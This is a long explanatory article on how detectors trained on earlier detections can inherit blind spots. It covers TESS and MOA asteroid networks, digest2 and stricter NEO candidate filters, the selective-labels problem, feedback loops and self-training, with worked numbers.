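The version trained only on real streaks learned entirely from the old system's successes, yet it found 656 streaks that the old system had missed. This is the repair case described earlier. The extra streaks had about the same spread of lengths as the scanners' finds, and a comparison by eye showed no obvious difference in brightness, though nobody measured it. The old system therefore seems to have missed mostly streaks like those it had already found, not the odd asteroids that the team had warned about.

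### Satellites and sample sizes

The mixed version did better still, finding 80% of the scanners' detections against 70%. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the two versions' misses overlapped as little as possible, a difference of 30 streaks in 317 is about 2.4 standard errors, though this is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds because one satellite can leave several streaks. Irureta-Goyena and colleagues offer as one possible explanation that the simulated streaks freed the detector from its predecessor's biases, but they believe the main explanation is different.

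Over 80% of the streaks in this second test, both the scanners' and the new ones, appeared to be artificial satellites, so the test mostly measured how well detectors trained on asteroids can find satellites. A tumbling satellite or piece of debris can leave a streak that looks just like an asteroid's, and the system separates them only later, when it works out the orbit. In 2018, Ye and colleagues estimated that about half of their own "real" detections were also artificial. If over 80% of the scanners' 317 streaks were satellites, at most about 63 were asteroids, and the whole difference between the two versions could come from satellites.

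The amount of training data also differed. The mixed set had about 45 times as many streaks as the real one, and the team gave every version the same number of passes through its data. With 16 images at a time, 32 passes and one streak per image, training would have adjusted the real-data version about 900 times and the mixed version about 41,000 times. The real-data version might have done worse for that reason alone. But it did about as well as the mixed version on the 115 asteroids, so it can't have been badly undertrained for familiar kinds of streaks.

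A fairer comparison would have matched 450 real streaks with 450 simulated ones. The survey could then have tested both versions on asteroids that other telescopes discovered and the Zwicky pipeline missed. Ye and colleagues found that the first step alone lost more than a quarter of the sightings of known asteroids, so such cases exist. If the real-data version missed those asteroids and the mixed version found them, that would be direct evidence of an inherited blind spot.

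The experiment covers a single step from an old detector to a new one, but the survey has been through several generations. The training examples for DeepStreaks included candidates that had passed an earlier classifier, and those for the new network included candidates that had passed the later pipeline. However, simulated streaks and hand-labelled images were also added over the generations, and nobody has run all the detectors on the same asteroids to see whether they gradually stopped finding some kind of object.

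### Undiscovered asteroids as empty sky

TESS was built to look for planets around other stars. It observes one strip of sky for about 27 days at a time, and in its first two years it saved a full image every half hour. Roughly 30,000 known asteroids appear in the images of each strip.

Powell and colleagues got their labels from JPL Horizons, a service of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that calculates where each known body should appear. They labelled a small ellipse of pixels around each predicted position "asteroid" and all other pixels "no asteroid". Their network takes in blocks of 64 by 64 pixels over 64 consecutive images, which span 32 hours, and gives every pixel in every image a score. They trained one copy on the southern sky and used it to search the northern sky, and did the reverse with a second copy. Each copy therefore searched only images it had not been trained on, but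 the labels for both came from the same incomplete catalogue.

The result is the counter-training mentioned earlier, in which undiscovered asteroids serve as negative examples. When an orbit is outdated, the label marks empty pixels along the predicted path as an asteroid and the real asteroid's pixels as empty. One such track can add thousands of mislabeled pixels to the training set.

The team's choice of training blocks also limited the harm, although they made it for a different reason. More than three quarters of the blocks contained no known asteroid. When the network trained on randomly chosen blocks, it learned to predict no asteroids anywhere, which was nearly always right. The team therefore kept only blocks with at least 100 labelled asteroid pixels, so any undiscovered asteroids in the other blocks never served as negative examples.

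The problem is worse for fainter asteroids. Catalogues include nearly all bright asteroids but a smaller share of faint ones. When a bright asteroid is wrongly labelled as empty sky, the training data therefore still contains many similar asteroids with correct labels. For faint asteroids, a smaller majority of the labels are correct, and the traces are also harder to tell from noise.

Powell and colleagues had to decide how faint a labelled asteroid could be. The network can detect almost nothing fainter than about magnitude 21 in TESS images. With a limit of 21, every known asteroid between magnitudes 21 and 22 would have become a negative example, and the network could not have learned to find them. A fainter limit would train the network to mark pixels where nothing is visible, which also interferes with learning. They chose magnitude 22 and accepted that risk. Training a second network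 with a limit of 21 would have shown whether this was the better choice.

### Counting false alarms with an incomplete catalogue

The same gaps made it hard for Powell and colleagues to measure precision, because any asteroid the network found that was missing from the catalogue counted as a false alarm. Of the pixels labelled "no asteroid", about 570 billion scored below 0.001, as they should have, but about 270 billion scored above 0.999. Only about 190 million pixels labelled as asteroids scored that high. Taken at face value, these counts put precision below 1% at any threshold.

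Powell and colleagues responded by assuming that when the network's score is very close to 0 or 1 and contradicts the label, the label is wrong. They left the labels unchanged but dropped all pixels with scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 from the evaluation and recalculated. The area under the curve of precision against completeness, roughly the average precision over all thresholds, rose to 0.32. Random guessing would score 0.002.

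Missing labels can account for only a small part of those 270 billion pixels. The pixels make up close to a third of the count, while known asteroids down to magnitude 22 fill 0.2% of it. If most of the pixels showed real asteroids, the undiscovered ones would have to cover more than 100 times as much of the images as all the known ones. Most must be ordinary false alarms, perhaps from scattered light or camera artefacts, which can spread over many neighbouring pixels. Leaving these pixels out keeps some real asteroids from being counted as false alarms, but it also removes the network's most confident mistakes from the count.

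The true precision is therefore unknown, but it is higher than the first calculated value and could be far lower than the second. Counting pixels also overstates the practical problem, because the team accepts a track only if it extends beyond a single block, which will exclude many artefacts. Manually checking a random sample of the high-confidence detections would reveal more about the precision than any recalculation with the old labels.

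Completeness is easier to measure, at least for known asteroids, but it depends on how many false alarms one tolerates. With the threshold set for 10% precision (on the second way of counting), the network finds half of the known asteroids at magnitude 21.1. With the threshold set for 50% precision, it finds half of them at magnitude 19.6, where asteroids are about four times as bright.

### Directions, speeds and new tracks

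Most catalogued asteroids orbit close to the plane of the planets, so in TESS images most of them drift in nearly the same direction. A network trained on unaltered images might learn to associate asteroids with that direction. Powell and colleagues prevented this by randomly rotating or mirroring each block and playing half of the blocks backwards, which gives 16 equally likely versions of each. Among the brighter asteroids, the network's scores show no obvious dependence on the tilt of the orbit.

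Speed was harder to deal with than direction, because turning a block around changes an asteroid's direction but not its speed, and fast asteroids are rare. *AI-enabled Asteroid detection in TESS data* (2025), an earlier conference abstract by Martinez Palomera, Powell and colleagues, reported no bias against fast-moving asteroids. The full paper, however, reports that asteroids moving faster than about 300 arcseconds an hour tend to get low scores, and that there is a slight decline at lower speeds too.

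Part of the reason is that an asteroid moving at 300 arcseconds an hour smears over about seven pixels in a half-hour exposure, so each pixel receives less of its light. But Powell and colleagues blame the training data more than the method, because the network adapted to the speeds that are common among known asteroids. They suggest adding artificial fast asteroids to the training data. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a weakness that came from the makeup of the catalogue, although wrong labels needn't have contributed to it. The same weakness would arise if fast asteroids were correctly labelled but rare.

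However, the network also found tracks that were missing from its labels. The paper shows three examples from one corner of the sky, none of them visible in any single image. To check them, the team aligned the images along each suspected path and combined them, so that light from a moving object would add up while stars blurred away. All three then appeared at more than eight times the noise level.

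Combining 64 images improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 8, the square root of 64, which is equivalent to about 2.3 magnitudes. An earlier search of single TESS images had found 90% of asteroids at magnitude 19, so a limit near 21 is about what one would expect if the network had learned to combine images this way. Counter-training evidently didn't prevent it from learning to do so. Powell and colleagues think the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones.

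The combined images are encouraging, but they aren't independent confirmation because they reuse the pixels that led the network to select those paths. An orbit that fits, or a sighting from another telescope, would be much stronger evidence. When the paper came out, the team was vetting the tracks and discussing submission with the Minor Planet Center. NASA's *TESS News Bulletin* described the method in June 2026 but did not include the number of tracks that had been confirmed, and the team doesn't appear to have published a count since.

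Powell and colleagues say that next time they would correct the labels during training, so that the network's confident detections no longer count as negatives. That could undo some of the counter-training. It would also add the network's own answers to its labels, including any confident mistakes among those 270 billion pixels.

### Checking the "no asteroid" examples by eye

A smaller project took more care with its negative examples. MOA (Microlensing Observations in Astrophysics) is a Japanese and New Zealand survey that looks for brief brightenings of distant stars. Its telescope points mostly at the centre of the Milky Way, where the stars are extremely closely packed, and it has photographed thousands of asteroids by accident.

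Cowan, Bond and Reyes (2022), in *Towards Asteroid Detection in Microlensing Surveys with Deep Learning*, used known asteroids as their first training labels. They looked up which ones should have crossed one part of the camera's view between 2006 and 2019, and combined each night's images so that a moving asteroid showed up as a row of dots.

One advantage of using orbits to label training examples, which applies to TESS too, is that asteroids move. An asteroid found against a sparse field may cross the Milky Way years later, and its orbit then provides a labelled example from a crowded field, even if no existing software could have detected it there. Such examples could fill the kind of gap that crowding leaves in a catalogue. This helps less with very distant bodies, which stay in front of the same dense stars for years.

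The team then lost some of that advantage. Based on the orbits, 8,341 small image tiles should have contained part of a track, but the team could clearly see one in only 4,153. They dropped the rest, so the hardest cases never served as positive examples, but they weren't labelled as negatives either.

For the negatives, the team drew 20,480 random tiles with no known asteroid, inspected them by eye and removed any that might contain an unknown one, leaving 19,682. The check removed about 4% of the tiles that the catalogue would have labelled "no asteroid". That is a rough estimate of how many would have taught the model to reject real asteroids, because some of the removed tiles surely contained only noise, and asteroids too faint to see will have stayed in.

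One test showed that results on held-out data from the same source can be misleading. The team trained a group of classifiers to decide whether a tile contained a track, and a second kind of network to draw a box around each track. The classifiers did well on images from other fields and other parts of the camera, finding 97.67% of the tracks. The second network reached an average precision of about 91% on held-out tiles from its own part of the camera, but it detected nothing on images from elsewhere.

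Cowan and colleagues then ran the classifiers on all 543,595 tiles without known asteroids and got 50,227 candidates, or 9% of the tiles. In the random sample, people had found something suspicious in 4%. Even if every suspicious tile held a real asteroid and the classifiers caught them all, that would explain only about 21,000 candidates. The other 29,000 would be false alarms or objects that people can't see in the images.

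The team was still sorting through the candidates when the paper appeared. *Towards asteroid discovery with deep learning in large datasets* (Cowan, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were running the networks on the whole archive, two decades of images, to find both known and new asteroids. They had said in the first paper that they would retrain as more labelled data came in. Comparing successive networks, each trained on the confirmed finds of the one before, would start to show whether a blind spot grows from one generation to the next. None of these projects has published such a comparison, so their evidence covers only one round of training on earlier detections.

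## How a filter decides which asteroid candidates are checked

Astronomers don't have enough telescope time to follow up every candidate. For possible near-Earth objects, whose closest approach to the Sun is less than 1.3 times the Earth's distance from it, the Minor Planet Center first selects the promising candidates and posts them on a public web page, the Near-Earth Object Confirmation Page. Observers around the world then pick targets from it.

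Once astronomers have made enough follow-up observations to compute a candidate's orbit, they can label it as a near-Earth object or an ordinary asteroid, which here means anything else, usually an asteroid in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. These labels are very reliable. But a candidate that the center doesn't post gets a label only if a telescope happens to photograph it again, so most labelled examples are objects that an earlier program rated as promising.

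### How digest2 scores a tracklet

That program is digest2, which Keys, Vereš and colleagues (2019), in *The digest2 NEO Classification Code*, describe in detail. A tracklet gives an asteroid's position, brightness and motion across the sky, but almost no information about its distance or its motion towards or away from the observer. Many different orbits fit the same tracklet, so digest2 works out which kind is most likely:

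1. It tries many distances, from 0.05 to 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and many directions of motion. It keeps the combinations in which the object orbits the Sun.
2. Each combination gives a complete orbit. With the distance fixed, the observed brightness also gives a rough size.
3. The program looks up how many objects with similar orbits and sizes exist in a model of the solar system. The version that Keys and colleagues describe contains over 14 million simulated objects.
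4. It adds up the near-Earth objects (*N*) and all the others (*M*) among the matches. The score is 100 × *N*/(*N* + *M*).

To decide which candidates to post, the center uses a version of the model that represents only undiscovered objects. A companion program makes this version by subtracting every catalogued asteroid with a well-determined orbit from the full model. The center can leave these asteroids out because it has already checked whether the tracklet belongs to a known object. Suppose a tracklet matches 40 near-Earth objects and 400 others in the full model, which gives a score of 9. If the catalogue already contains 10 of the 40 and 390 of the 400, then 30 and 10 remain, and the score is 75.

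The center normally posts a tracklet that scores 65 or more. It chose that threshold so that about half the posted objects would turn out to be near-Earth.

The score depends on the population model, but perhaps only weakly. According to *Improvement of digest2 NEO Classification Code* (2023), scores from an updated model had much the same distribution as the old ones. A more basic limitation is that digest2 considers only orbits bound to the Sun, so it has no category for interstellar objects. The first one discovered, 'Oumuamua in 2017, scored 100 as a near-Earth object because of its motion. Keys and colleagues point out that without a high score it would never have reached the NEO Confirmation Page or received follow-up.

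### Near-Earth objects below the threshold

In January 2017, 14% of the tracklets from near-Earth objects scored below 65. Most of the low-scoring objects move at the slow speeds typical of the main belt. They tend to lie near the plane of the planets, either in the morning and evening sky or roughly opposite the Sun. Fast objects and those far from that plane nearly always score 100.

An asteroid with a low score can score higher later, because its apparent motion changes as it and the Earth travel around the Sun. Keys and colleagues simulated ten years of nightly tracklets for 16,230 known near-Earth objects. Although 28% of the tracklets scored below 65, only 0.4% of the objects never reached 65 while visible.

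The 0.4% figure is probably too low. The simulation used catalogued objects, many of which were added because they had once scored high enough for the center to post them, so asteroids that always score low would be scarce in the sample. The simulation also assumed a tracklet on every night that an object was visible, which real surveys don't achieve. The team scored a separate population of 14,458 simulated near-Earth objects, which avoids the first problem, but didn't report what share of them never reach a score of 65.

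The threshold's effect is visible in the discovery records. When Keys and colleagues plotted the score's error rates against possible thresholds, the curves for newly discovered objects had a kink at the posting threshold for that year, which was 50 in the 2011 data and 65 in the 2017 data. The curves for all tracklets and for simulated ones had no kink. Near-Earth objects that score below the threshold are less likely to get immediate follow-up, so many of them are missing from the discovery records. An estimate of how many near-Earth objects digest2 misclassifies would therefore be too low if it used only those records.

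The center had lowered the threshold to 50 in 2010, partly because more telescopes had become available, and raised it back to 65 in mid-2012. *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods* (Vereš, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lower threshold brought a flood of ordinary asteroids without a significant increase in near-Earth discoveries. Keys and colleagues, however, say the center raised it again because of a lack of follow-up for the low-scoring candidates. If observers ignored those candidates, the small number of discoveries among them is weak evidence that few were near-Earth.

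More recently, Vereš and colleagues recommended raising the threshold by a few points, because candidates with scores from 65 to 70 included only 37 near-Earth objects and 826 ordinary asteroids between 2019 and 2023. The difference is so large that near-Earth objects probably are scarce in that range, but the same caution applies because the count leaves out candidates that nobody confirmed.

### Two stricter filters

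Vereš and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of ordinary asteroids on the page. They collected 36,046 discovery tracklets (the first tracklet of each object posted between March 2019 and December 2024). Of these, 19,019 came from new near-Earth objects and 9,306 from new ordinary asteroids. Most of the rest came from known or unconfirmed objects, and a few came from satellites or errors.

Both filters use the full output of digest2, which can score a tracklet for over a dozen kinds of orbit. The simpler filter rejects a candidate if its score for some other kind of orbit, such as that of Jupiter's companion asteroids, is above a cutoff. The team tried three levels of strictness. For the strictest, they set each cutoff so that it would reject at most two near-Earth objects from the 2019–2023 data. On the 2024 data, the filter at this level removed 278 of 1,308 ordinary asteroids (21%)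 and wrongly removed 4 of 3,427 near-Earth objects.

The other filter is a classifier that learns from the 2019–2023 objects how to combine all the scores. Vereš and colleagues tried four types and chose a simple linear one because it missed the fewest near-Earth objects. They report that it correctly identified more than 80% of the ordinary asteroids. But it misclassified 189 of the 3,428 near-Earth objects in the 2024 data, or 5.5%. These were mostly slow movers, which digest2 already tends to score low.

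The team trained and tested both filters only on objects that follow-up observations had identified, leaving out the 3,725 candidates that were initially unconfirmed. This avoids treating a missing label as a negative one, as happened with undiscovered asteroids in the TESS images, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. All but a few training examples had scored at least 65, and staff had added the exceptions by hand, including one with a score of 7. Slow near-Earth objects were therefore underrepresented before training began. If the center used the classifier, it would reject more of them, amplifying the existing blind spot.

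### Whether later observations would rescue the rejected objects

Vereš and colleagues argue that the real loss would be much smaller than 5.5%. They ran the classifier on every later tracklet of the 189 misclassified objects, and it classified 140 of them correctly at least once, usually within a few days of discovery. Four of the other 49 were already known, which leaves 45 new objects, or about 1% of the year's near-Earth objects. Most of the 45 belong to the Amor group, whose orbits lie entirely outside the Earth's, and none is on the list of potentially hazardous asteroids.

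The weakness of this argument is that the center had posted all 189 objects. Some of the later tracklets exist because observers saw an object on the page and then observed it. Had the filter been in use, the center wouldn't have posted those objects, and those observers wouldn't have looked for them. This is an inference from how the page works, since the paper doesn't separate the 140 rescues by the reason for the later observation.

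Some of the rescues would still happen. Survey telescopes photograph large areas of sky regardless of which candidates are on the page, and a later survey tracklet with a better score could get the object posted. In the paper's data, observatories contributed 4,150 follow-up tracklets from 13,030 pointings for 884 ordinary asteroids that the classifier had correctly rejected. About half of the pointings came from large surveys, and Vereš and colleagues count those as incidental. If the misjudged near-Earth objects had a similar mix of observations, many would have had at least one tracklet that didn't depend on posting.

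However, individual objects can differ greatly from the average, and targeted observers probably supply many of the tracklets from the first few days, when most of the rescues happened. The true loss for 2024 is therefore between about 1% and 5.5%. The team could narrow this range by repeating the test using only later tracklets from telescopes that weren't aiming at the object.

### The candidates that nobody confirmed

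About 11% of posted candidates, some 600 a year, don't get enough follow-up and are lost, at least for now. Vereš and colleagues applied their classifier to the 3,190 candidates that were still unconfirmed, and it classified 2,620 of them (82%) as near-Earth objects. Correcting for the classifier's error rates on the 2024 data gives a share between 80% and 85%, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting counts of rejected ordinary asteroids is used.

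An estimate published in 2018 supports this. It was based on the share of confirmed candidates that turned out to be near-Earth at each digest2 score (93% at a score of 100, but only 37% at 95). Applying those shares to the unconfirmed candidates gave 926 lost near-Earth objects, give or take 50, in three and a half years of data from 2013 to 2016, or 18% of the number discovered in the same period. The classifier's 2,620 for 2019 to 2024 equal 14% of the near-Earth objects discovered in those years.

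The two results are similar, but both assume that unconfirmed candidates resemble confirmed ones with the same scores. One reason to doubt this is that, of 535 initially unconfirmed candidates that astronomers later matched to known objects, the classifier rated only 255 (48%) as near-Earth. Vereš and colleagues attribute the difference to another selection effect, since ordinary asteroids are easier to match later. That is plausible, but it means that neither the confirmed candidates nor the later matches are a random sample of the lost ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe roughly half of the unconfirmed candidates as near-Earth but don't explain the lower figure.

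According to Vereš and colleagues, unconfirmed candidates tend to be either very faint or so fast that their predicted positions soon become useless. The 2018 analysis found that late reporting was another major cause of losses. When a survey took ten hours instead of two or three to submit a candidate, the chance of losing it doubled. Only 17 of the 1,594 unconfirmed candidates in that analysis had received any follow-up.

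### The case for filtering

The lost candidates are the main argument for a stricter filter. An observer who spends a night on an ordinary asteroid could have spent it following a real near-Earth object that was about to be lost. A stricter filter could therefore increase the number of near-Earth objects that astronomers confirm, even if it rejects some.

As a rough estimate, if 82% of the still-unconfirmed candidates are near-Earth, astronomers lose about 450 near-Earth objects a year. The simpler filter would have lost 4 objects in 2024, so astronomers could make up for that loss by using the time it saved to confirm just 1% of the 450. The classifier would have lost between 45 and 189, so they would have to confirm between 10% and 42%. If only half of the unconfirmed candidates are near-Earth, the classifier's range rises to between 16% and 69%.

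The case for the simpler filter is therefore strong. The classifier's benefit is less certain, because nobody has tested how many more candidates observers could confirm in the time it saves. Surveys made half of the pointings and would make them anyway. A small telescope that no longer has to follow a bright main-belt asteroid may be unable to see a very faint candidate, and extra time doesn't help with a fast one that a survey reported too late.

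The classifier mostly rejects slow, distant objects, while many of the candidates it would free up time to check are small and fast. Even if the catalogue grew overall, it could therefore be missing more of the slow asteroids, which matters to anyone who trains a detector on it.

The center doesn't appear to have adopted either filter. In its December 2025 newsletter, it counted 6,331 objects on the page that year, 5,013 of which were designated as new objects. It also announced plans for a new version of the page but didn't mention a learned filter. The February 2026 newsletter describes a new release of digest2 that fixes a bug and improves brightness conversions, and reports that two objects from the Rubin Observatory reached the page with high digest2 scores. Many of Rubin's discoveries don't depend on the page because the observatory links tracklets from several nights before submitting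 them.

### Selective labels

A bank that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid has the same problem, which computer scientists call selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial, which makes it hard to test whether a program would predict better than the judges.

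Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, the widest group with known outcomes. The program ranks them by risk and removes the riskiest until the share still released matches a stricter judge's. The researchers can then compare how often the remaining people failed to return to court with how often the people released by the stricter judge did. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases.

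Vereš and colleagues' test works in much the same way. The existing threshold of 65 corresponds to the lenient judge, and the new filter is stricter, so nearly everything it would remove has a label. This allowed the team to count 189 misjudged near-Earth objects. The same data contain almost no information about candidates below 65. To learn about those, the center would have to lower the threshold for a time, and observers would have to follow the low-scoring candidates as well, which they apparently didn't do between 2010 and 2012.

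Chance already provides a little of this information. The program chooses its trial orbits partly at random, so the same tracklet can score differently from one run to the next. Keys and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on a tracklet that the center had posted with a score of 66, and many runs scored it below 65. The object proved to be an ordinary asteroid. Only 0.7% of simulated near-Earth tracklets varied by more than three points, so the variation helps only very close to the threshold.

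A rejection can also carry information about the candidate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding experts' decisions to the training data where the experts consistently agree and their agreement seems to come from expertise. By that reasoning, a tracklet with a score of 0 could be labelled an ordinary asteroid without any follow-up, since most main-belt asteroids score about 0. But experts can also agree because they share a mistake, and a program's consistency isn't evidence of expertise, because it always gives the same input the same score. If digest2's rejections were used as labels, the slow near-Earth objects it misses would be wrongly labelled as ordinary asteroids.

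Researchers are still working on this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new methods for judging a new system when the data come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

### When attention drifts to one category

Selective labels become more dangerous when each round of results determines where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to districts with many recorded crimes. Officers record crimes where they patrol, so the software sends more officers to the same places. The paper models this loop with an urn, a container of coloured balls that mathematicians use to study processes in which an outcome becomes more likely each time it occurs.

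The same urn can model an astronomer who has time to check one candidate a night. Red balls stand for fast candidates and black balls for slow ones. Each night she draws a ball, puts it back, and checks a candidate of that kind. If the candidate proves to be near-Earth, she adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise she adds nothing, so each night she can gain evidence only for the kind she checks.

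Suppose first that both kinds are equally likely to be near-Earth. Her attention can still settle at any split between them. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share of black balls falls between about 39% and 61% in roughly two cases out of three. Luck in the early draws permanently affects the split, and she never learns that the two kinds are equally likely to be near-Earth.

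Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ at all, attention eventually goes entirely to the kind with the higher rate, as in their example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%. To see why, let *F* be the number of red balls, *S* the number of black balls, and *a* and *b* the shares of fast and slow candidates that are near-Earth. Each night, on average, *F* grows by *a* × *F*/(*F* + *S*) and *S* grows by *b* × *S*/(*F* + *S*). The percentage growth of *F* is therefore *a*/*b* times that of *S*, so *S* grows in proportion to *F* raised to the power *b*/*a*. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the number of black balls keeps increasing but their share shrinks towards zero.

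The limit can be very far away, however. The table shows the average course, ignoring chance, for an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour:

| Red balls in the urn | Share of black balls, rates 11% and 10% | Share of black balls, rates 80% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 45% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | 0.3% |

With rates of 11% and 10%, slow candidates still get about a third of the attention after 15,000 finds. With rates of 80% and 40%, they get less than a tenth after about 1,100 finds, although attention proportional to the rates would give them a third. The theorem is therefore most worrying in practice when the rates are far apart.

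Forgetting old records should speed up the drift, because each new find then carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use to simulate patrols in two Oakland districts, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving essentially all of them.

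Evidence that doesn't depend on where anyone chooses to look can stop the runaway feedback. In policing, this is crime reported by residents, and for asteroids it is chance observations by surveys. With rates of 80% and 40%, giving such evidence half the weight brings the share for slow candidates to 27%, close to the 33% that their rate warrants. At a tenth of the weight, the share is only 9%. Ensign and colleagues' formula assumes that these reports reflect the true rates, but they warn that real crime reports often don't. Surveys also detect some asteroids more readily than others.

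As a remedy, they also propose that if one district gets 90% of the visits, the software should discard 90% of the crimes officers find there and only 10% of those they find in the other district. The crimes it keeps then reflect the true rates. This corrects for unequal attention in the same way as the weights described earlier for unevenly labelled asteroids, and it has the same limit, which is that every district needs at least some visits.

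On the present confirmation page, a find takes a ball out of the urn instead of adding one, because digest2 uses a model of undiscovered objects. In the earlier example, 30 near-Earth objects and 10 others gave a score of 75. If astronomers find and catalogue 15 of those near-Earth objects and none of the others, the score for similar tracklets drops to 60 and the center stops posting them, so attention shifts away from familiar kinds of asteroid.

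A learned filter could reverse that. Vereš and colleagues mention that the center could quickly retrain its filter as new surveys change the mix of candidates. If it were retrained only on objects it had let through, each round of training would include fewer slow near-Earth objects. The center could guard against this by posting a random tenth of the rejected candidates anyway. In 2024 that would have added roughly 100 ordinary asteroids and around 19 of the 189 misjudged near-Earth objects to a list of about 6,000 candidates. Each of these additions could then count ten times in the next round of training.

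## What happens when classifiers are retrained on their own labels

The asteroid teams learned from earlier detections mainly because they had few other real examples. In self-training, engineers use a model's labels by choice. They start with a small set of labels they trust and a much larger pile of unlabelled inputs, and let a model label the pile:

1. Train a model, the teacher, on the trusted labels.
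2. Have the teacher score the unlabelled inputs.
3. Keep the inputs with confident scores, using the teacher's answers as labels ("pseudo-labels"), and drop the rest.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the trusted labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels often works. A teacher trained on a few hundred examples makes many errors because of accidents in those examples. If the errors are scattered, the student can average them out, as in the repair case described earlier. The student also trains on far more varied examples than the trusted set contains. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained using a version of this method.

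Errors that aren't scattered are harder to remove. Suppose the unlabelled pile contains 10,000 asteroids, and the engineers keep scores above 0.9 as "asteroid" and scores below 0.1 as "no asteroid":

| Asteroids in the pile | Teacher's score | What the student receives |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 bright, in sparse fields | 0.97 | 8,000 positive examples |
| 1,500 faint, in sparse fields | 0.40 | nothing |
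| 500 in crowded fields | 0.03 | 500 negative examples |

Faint asteroids make up 15% of the pile but none of the new positive examples. They don't become negative examples either, which is an advantage over treating everything without a label as empty. The 500 asteroids in crowded fields do become negative examples, because the teacher labels them empty with high confidence. Checking only the uncertain cases by hand wouldn't uncover this mistake.

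### Better classifiers from 300 million unlabelled pictures

The method had a major success at Google. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes, as the trusted set and about 300 million other pictures as the unlabelled pile.

An early model assigned each picture a class, and the team kept the pictures with a confidence above 0.3. For each class, they took at most the 130,000 most confident pictures. If a class had fewer, they duplicated some at random. This gave 130 million training pictures, 81 million of them unique.

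A teacher trained on ImageNet then labelled these pictures, and a larger student learned from them and from ImageNet together. The student became the next teacher, for three rounds in all. Accuracy on ImageNet's human-labelled test pictures went up each time:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model, no self-training | 85.5% |
| After round 1 | 87.6% |
| After round 2 | 88.1% |
| After round 3 | 88.4% |

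The self-trained model made a fifth fewer errors than the same large model trained only on ImageNet. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The third round also used a higher ratio of unlabelled to labelled pictures, so repetition alone may not explain its gain.

The "noise" in the name was meant to stop the student from merely copying the teacher, because a student that reproduces the teacher's scores exactly has nothing left to learn from the unlabelled pictures. The teacher labelled clean pictures, and the student was trained to give the same answers for shifted, distorted or recoloured versions, with parts of its own network randomly switched off. In a test with a smaller model, self-training with noise raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, but only to 84.3% without noise on the unlabelled pictures.

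Self-training also raised accuracy from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier models did badly on them. This is good evidence that a model trained on its own labels doesn't have to get worse at the cases it already handles badly.

But the conditions were favourable. The teacher was good to begin with, and the human labels stayed in the training data in every round. The team also knew that ImageNet's classes were of similar size, so they could balance the pseudo-labels to match, which especially helped the smaller models. An asteroid survey can't do this for a kind of asteroid that its detector doesn't recognise, because duplicating pictures only adds copies of the ones the detector has already found.

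### When mistakes become more confident

The same idea can fail badly when there are few trusted labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied a version in which one network is both teacher and student, relabelling the unlabelled pictures after every pass through the data. If the network fits its own wrong labels, it becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. The researchers call this confirmation bias.

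They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equally common classes, and kept the human labels for only 500 or 4,000 of them. They then tried two remedies. One was to put at least 16 trusted examples into every batch of 100. With 500 labels, a random batch would contain only about one. The other was "mixup", which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, so that the network learns to give less extreme answers. The table shows the share of pictures that the network classified wrongly:

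| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 trusted examples per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network that ignored the unlabelled pictures had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain self-training therefore clearly reduced the error with 4,000 labels but apparently increased it with 500. The comparison is rough, because Arazo and colleagues measured those two figures on different test pictures and used extra image distortions in training. With both remedies and these extra measures, self-training reduced the error to 8.8% with 500 labels.

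The network's confidence in its wrong answers grew during training, and both remedies reduced it. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias worsens as labels become scarcer, and that accurate pseudo-labels help most early in training, when the network would otherwise start to fit wrong ones.

This matters for rare objects because a detector can have many labels overall but very few for one kind. A survey with 100,000 labelled asteroids might have only 50 in crowded fields, and for those it would be closer to the 500-label case than to the 4,000-label one. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't test this directly, since its classes were equally common. Its training also included a penalty that pushed the network to use all ten labels equally often. That penalty relied on knowing how common each class was, and astronomers don't know how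 many crowded-field asteroids there should be.

### The likeliest label and the sampled label

Some inputs are ambiguous however good the teacher is. Suppose 30% of the cut-outs with a certain appearance contain an asteroid and 70% are empty, and the teacher has learned this correctly. It can label 100 new ones in two ways:

- **Likeliest label.** It labels all 100 "no asteroid" and is right about 70 of them.
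- **Sampled label.** It labels a random 30 "asteroid" and the other 70 "no asteroid". On average it is right about 58 (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), and only 9 of the 30 it calls asteroids are real.

The most likely label is better for a catalogue, but sampled labels have an advantage as training data because they preserve the fact that 30% of such cut-outs contain an asteroid. That information is lost when every cut-out gets its most likely label.

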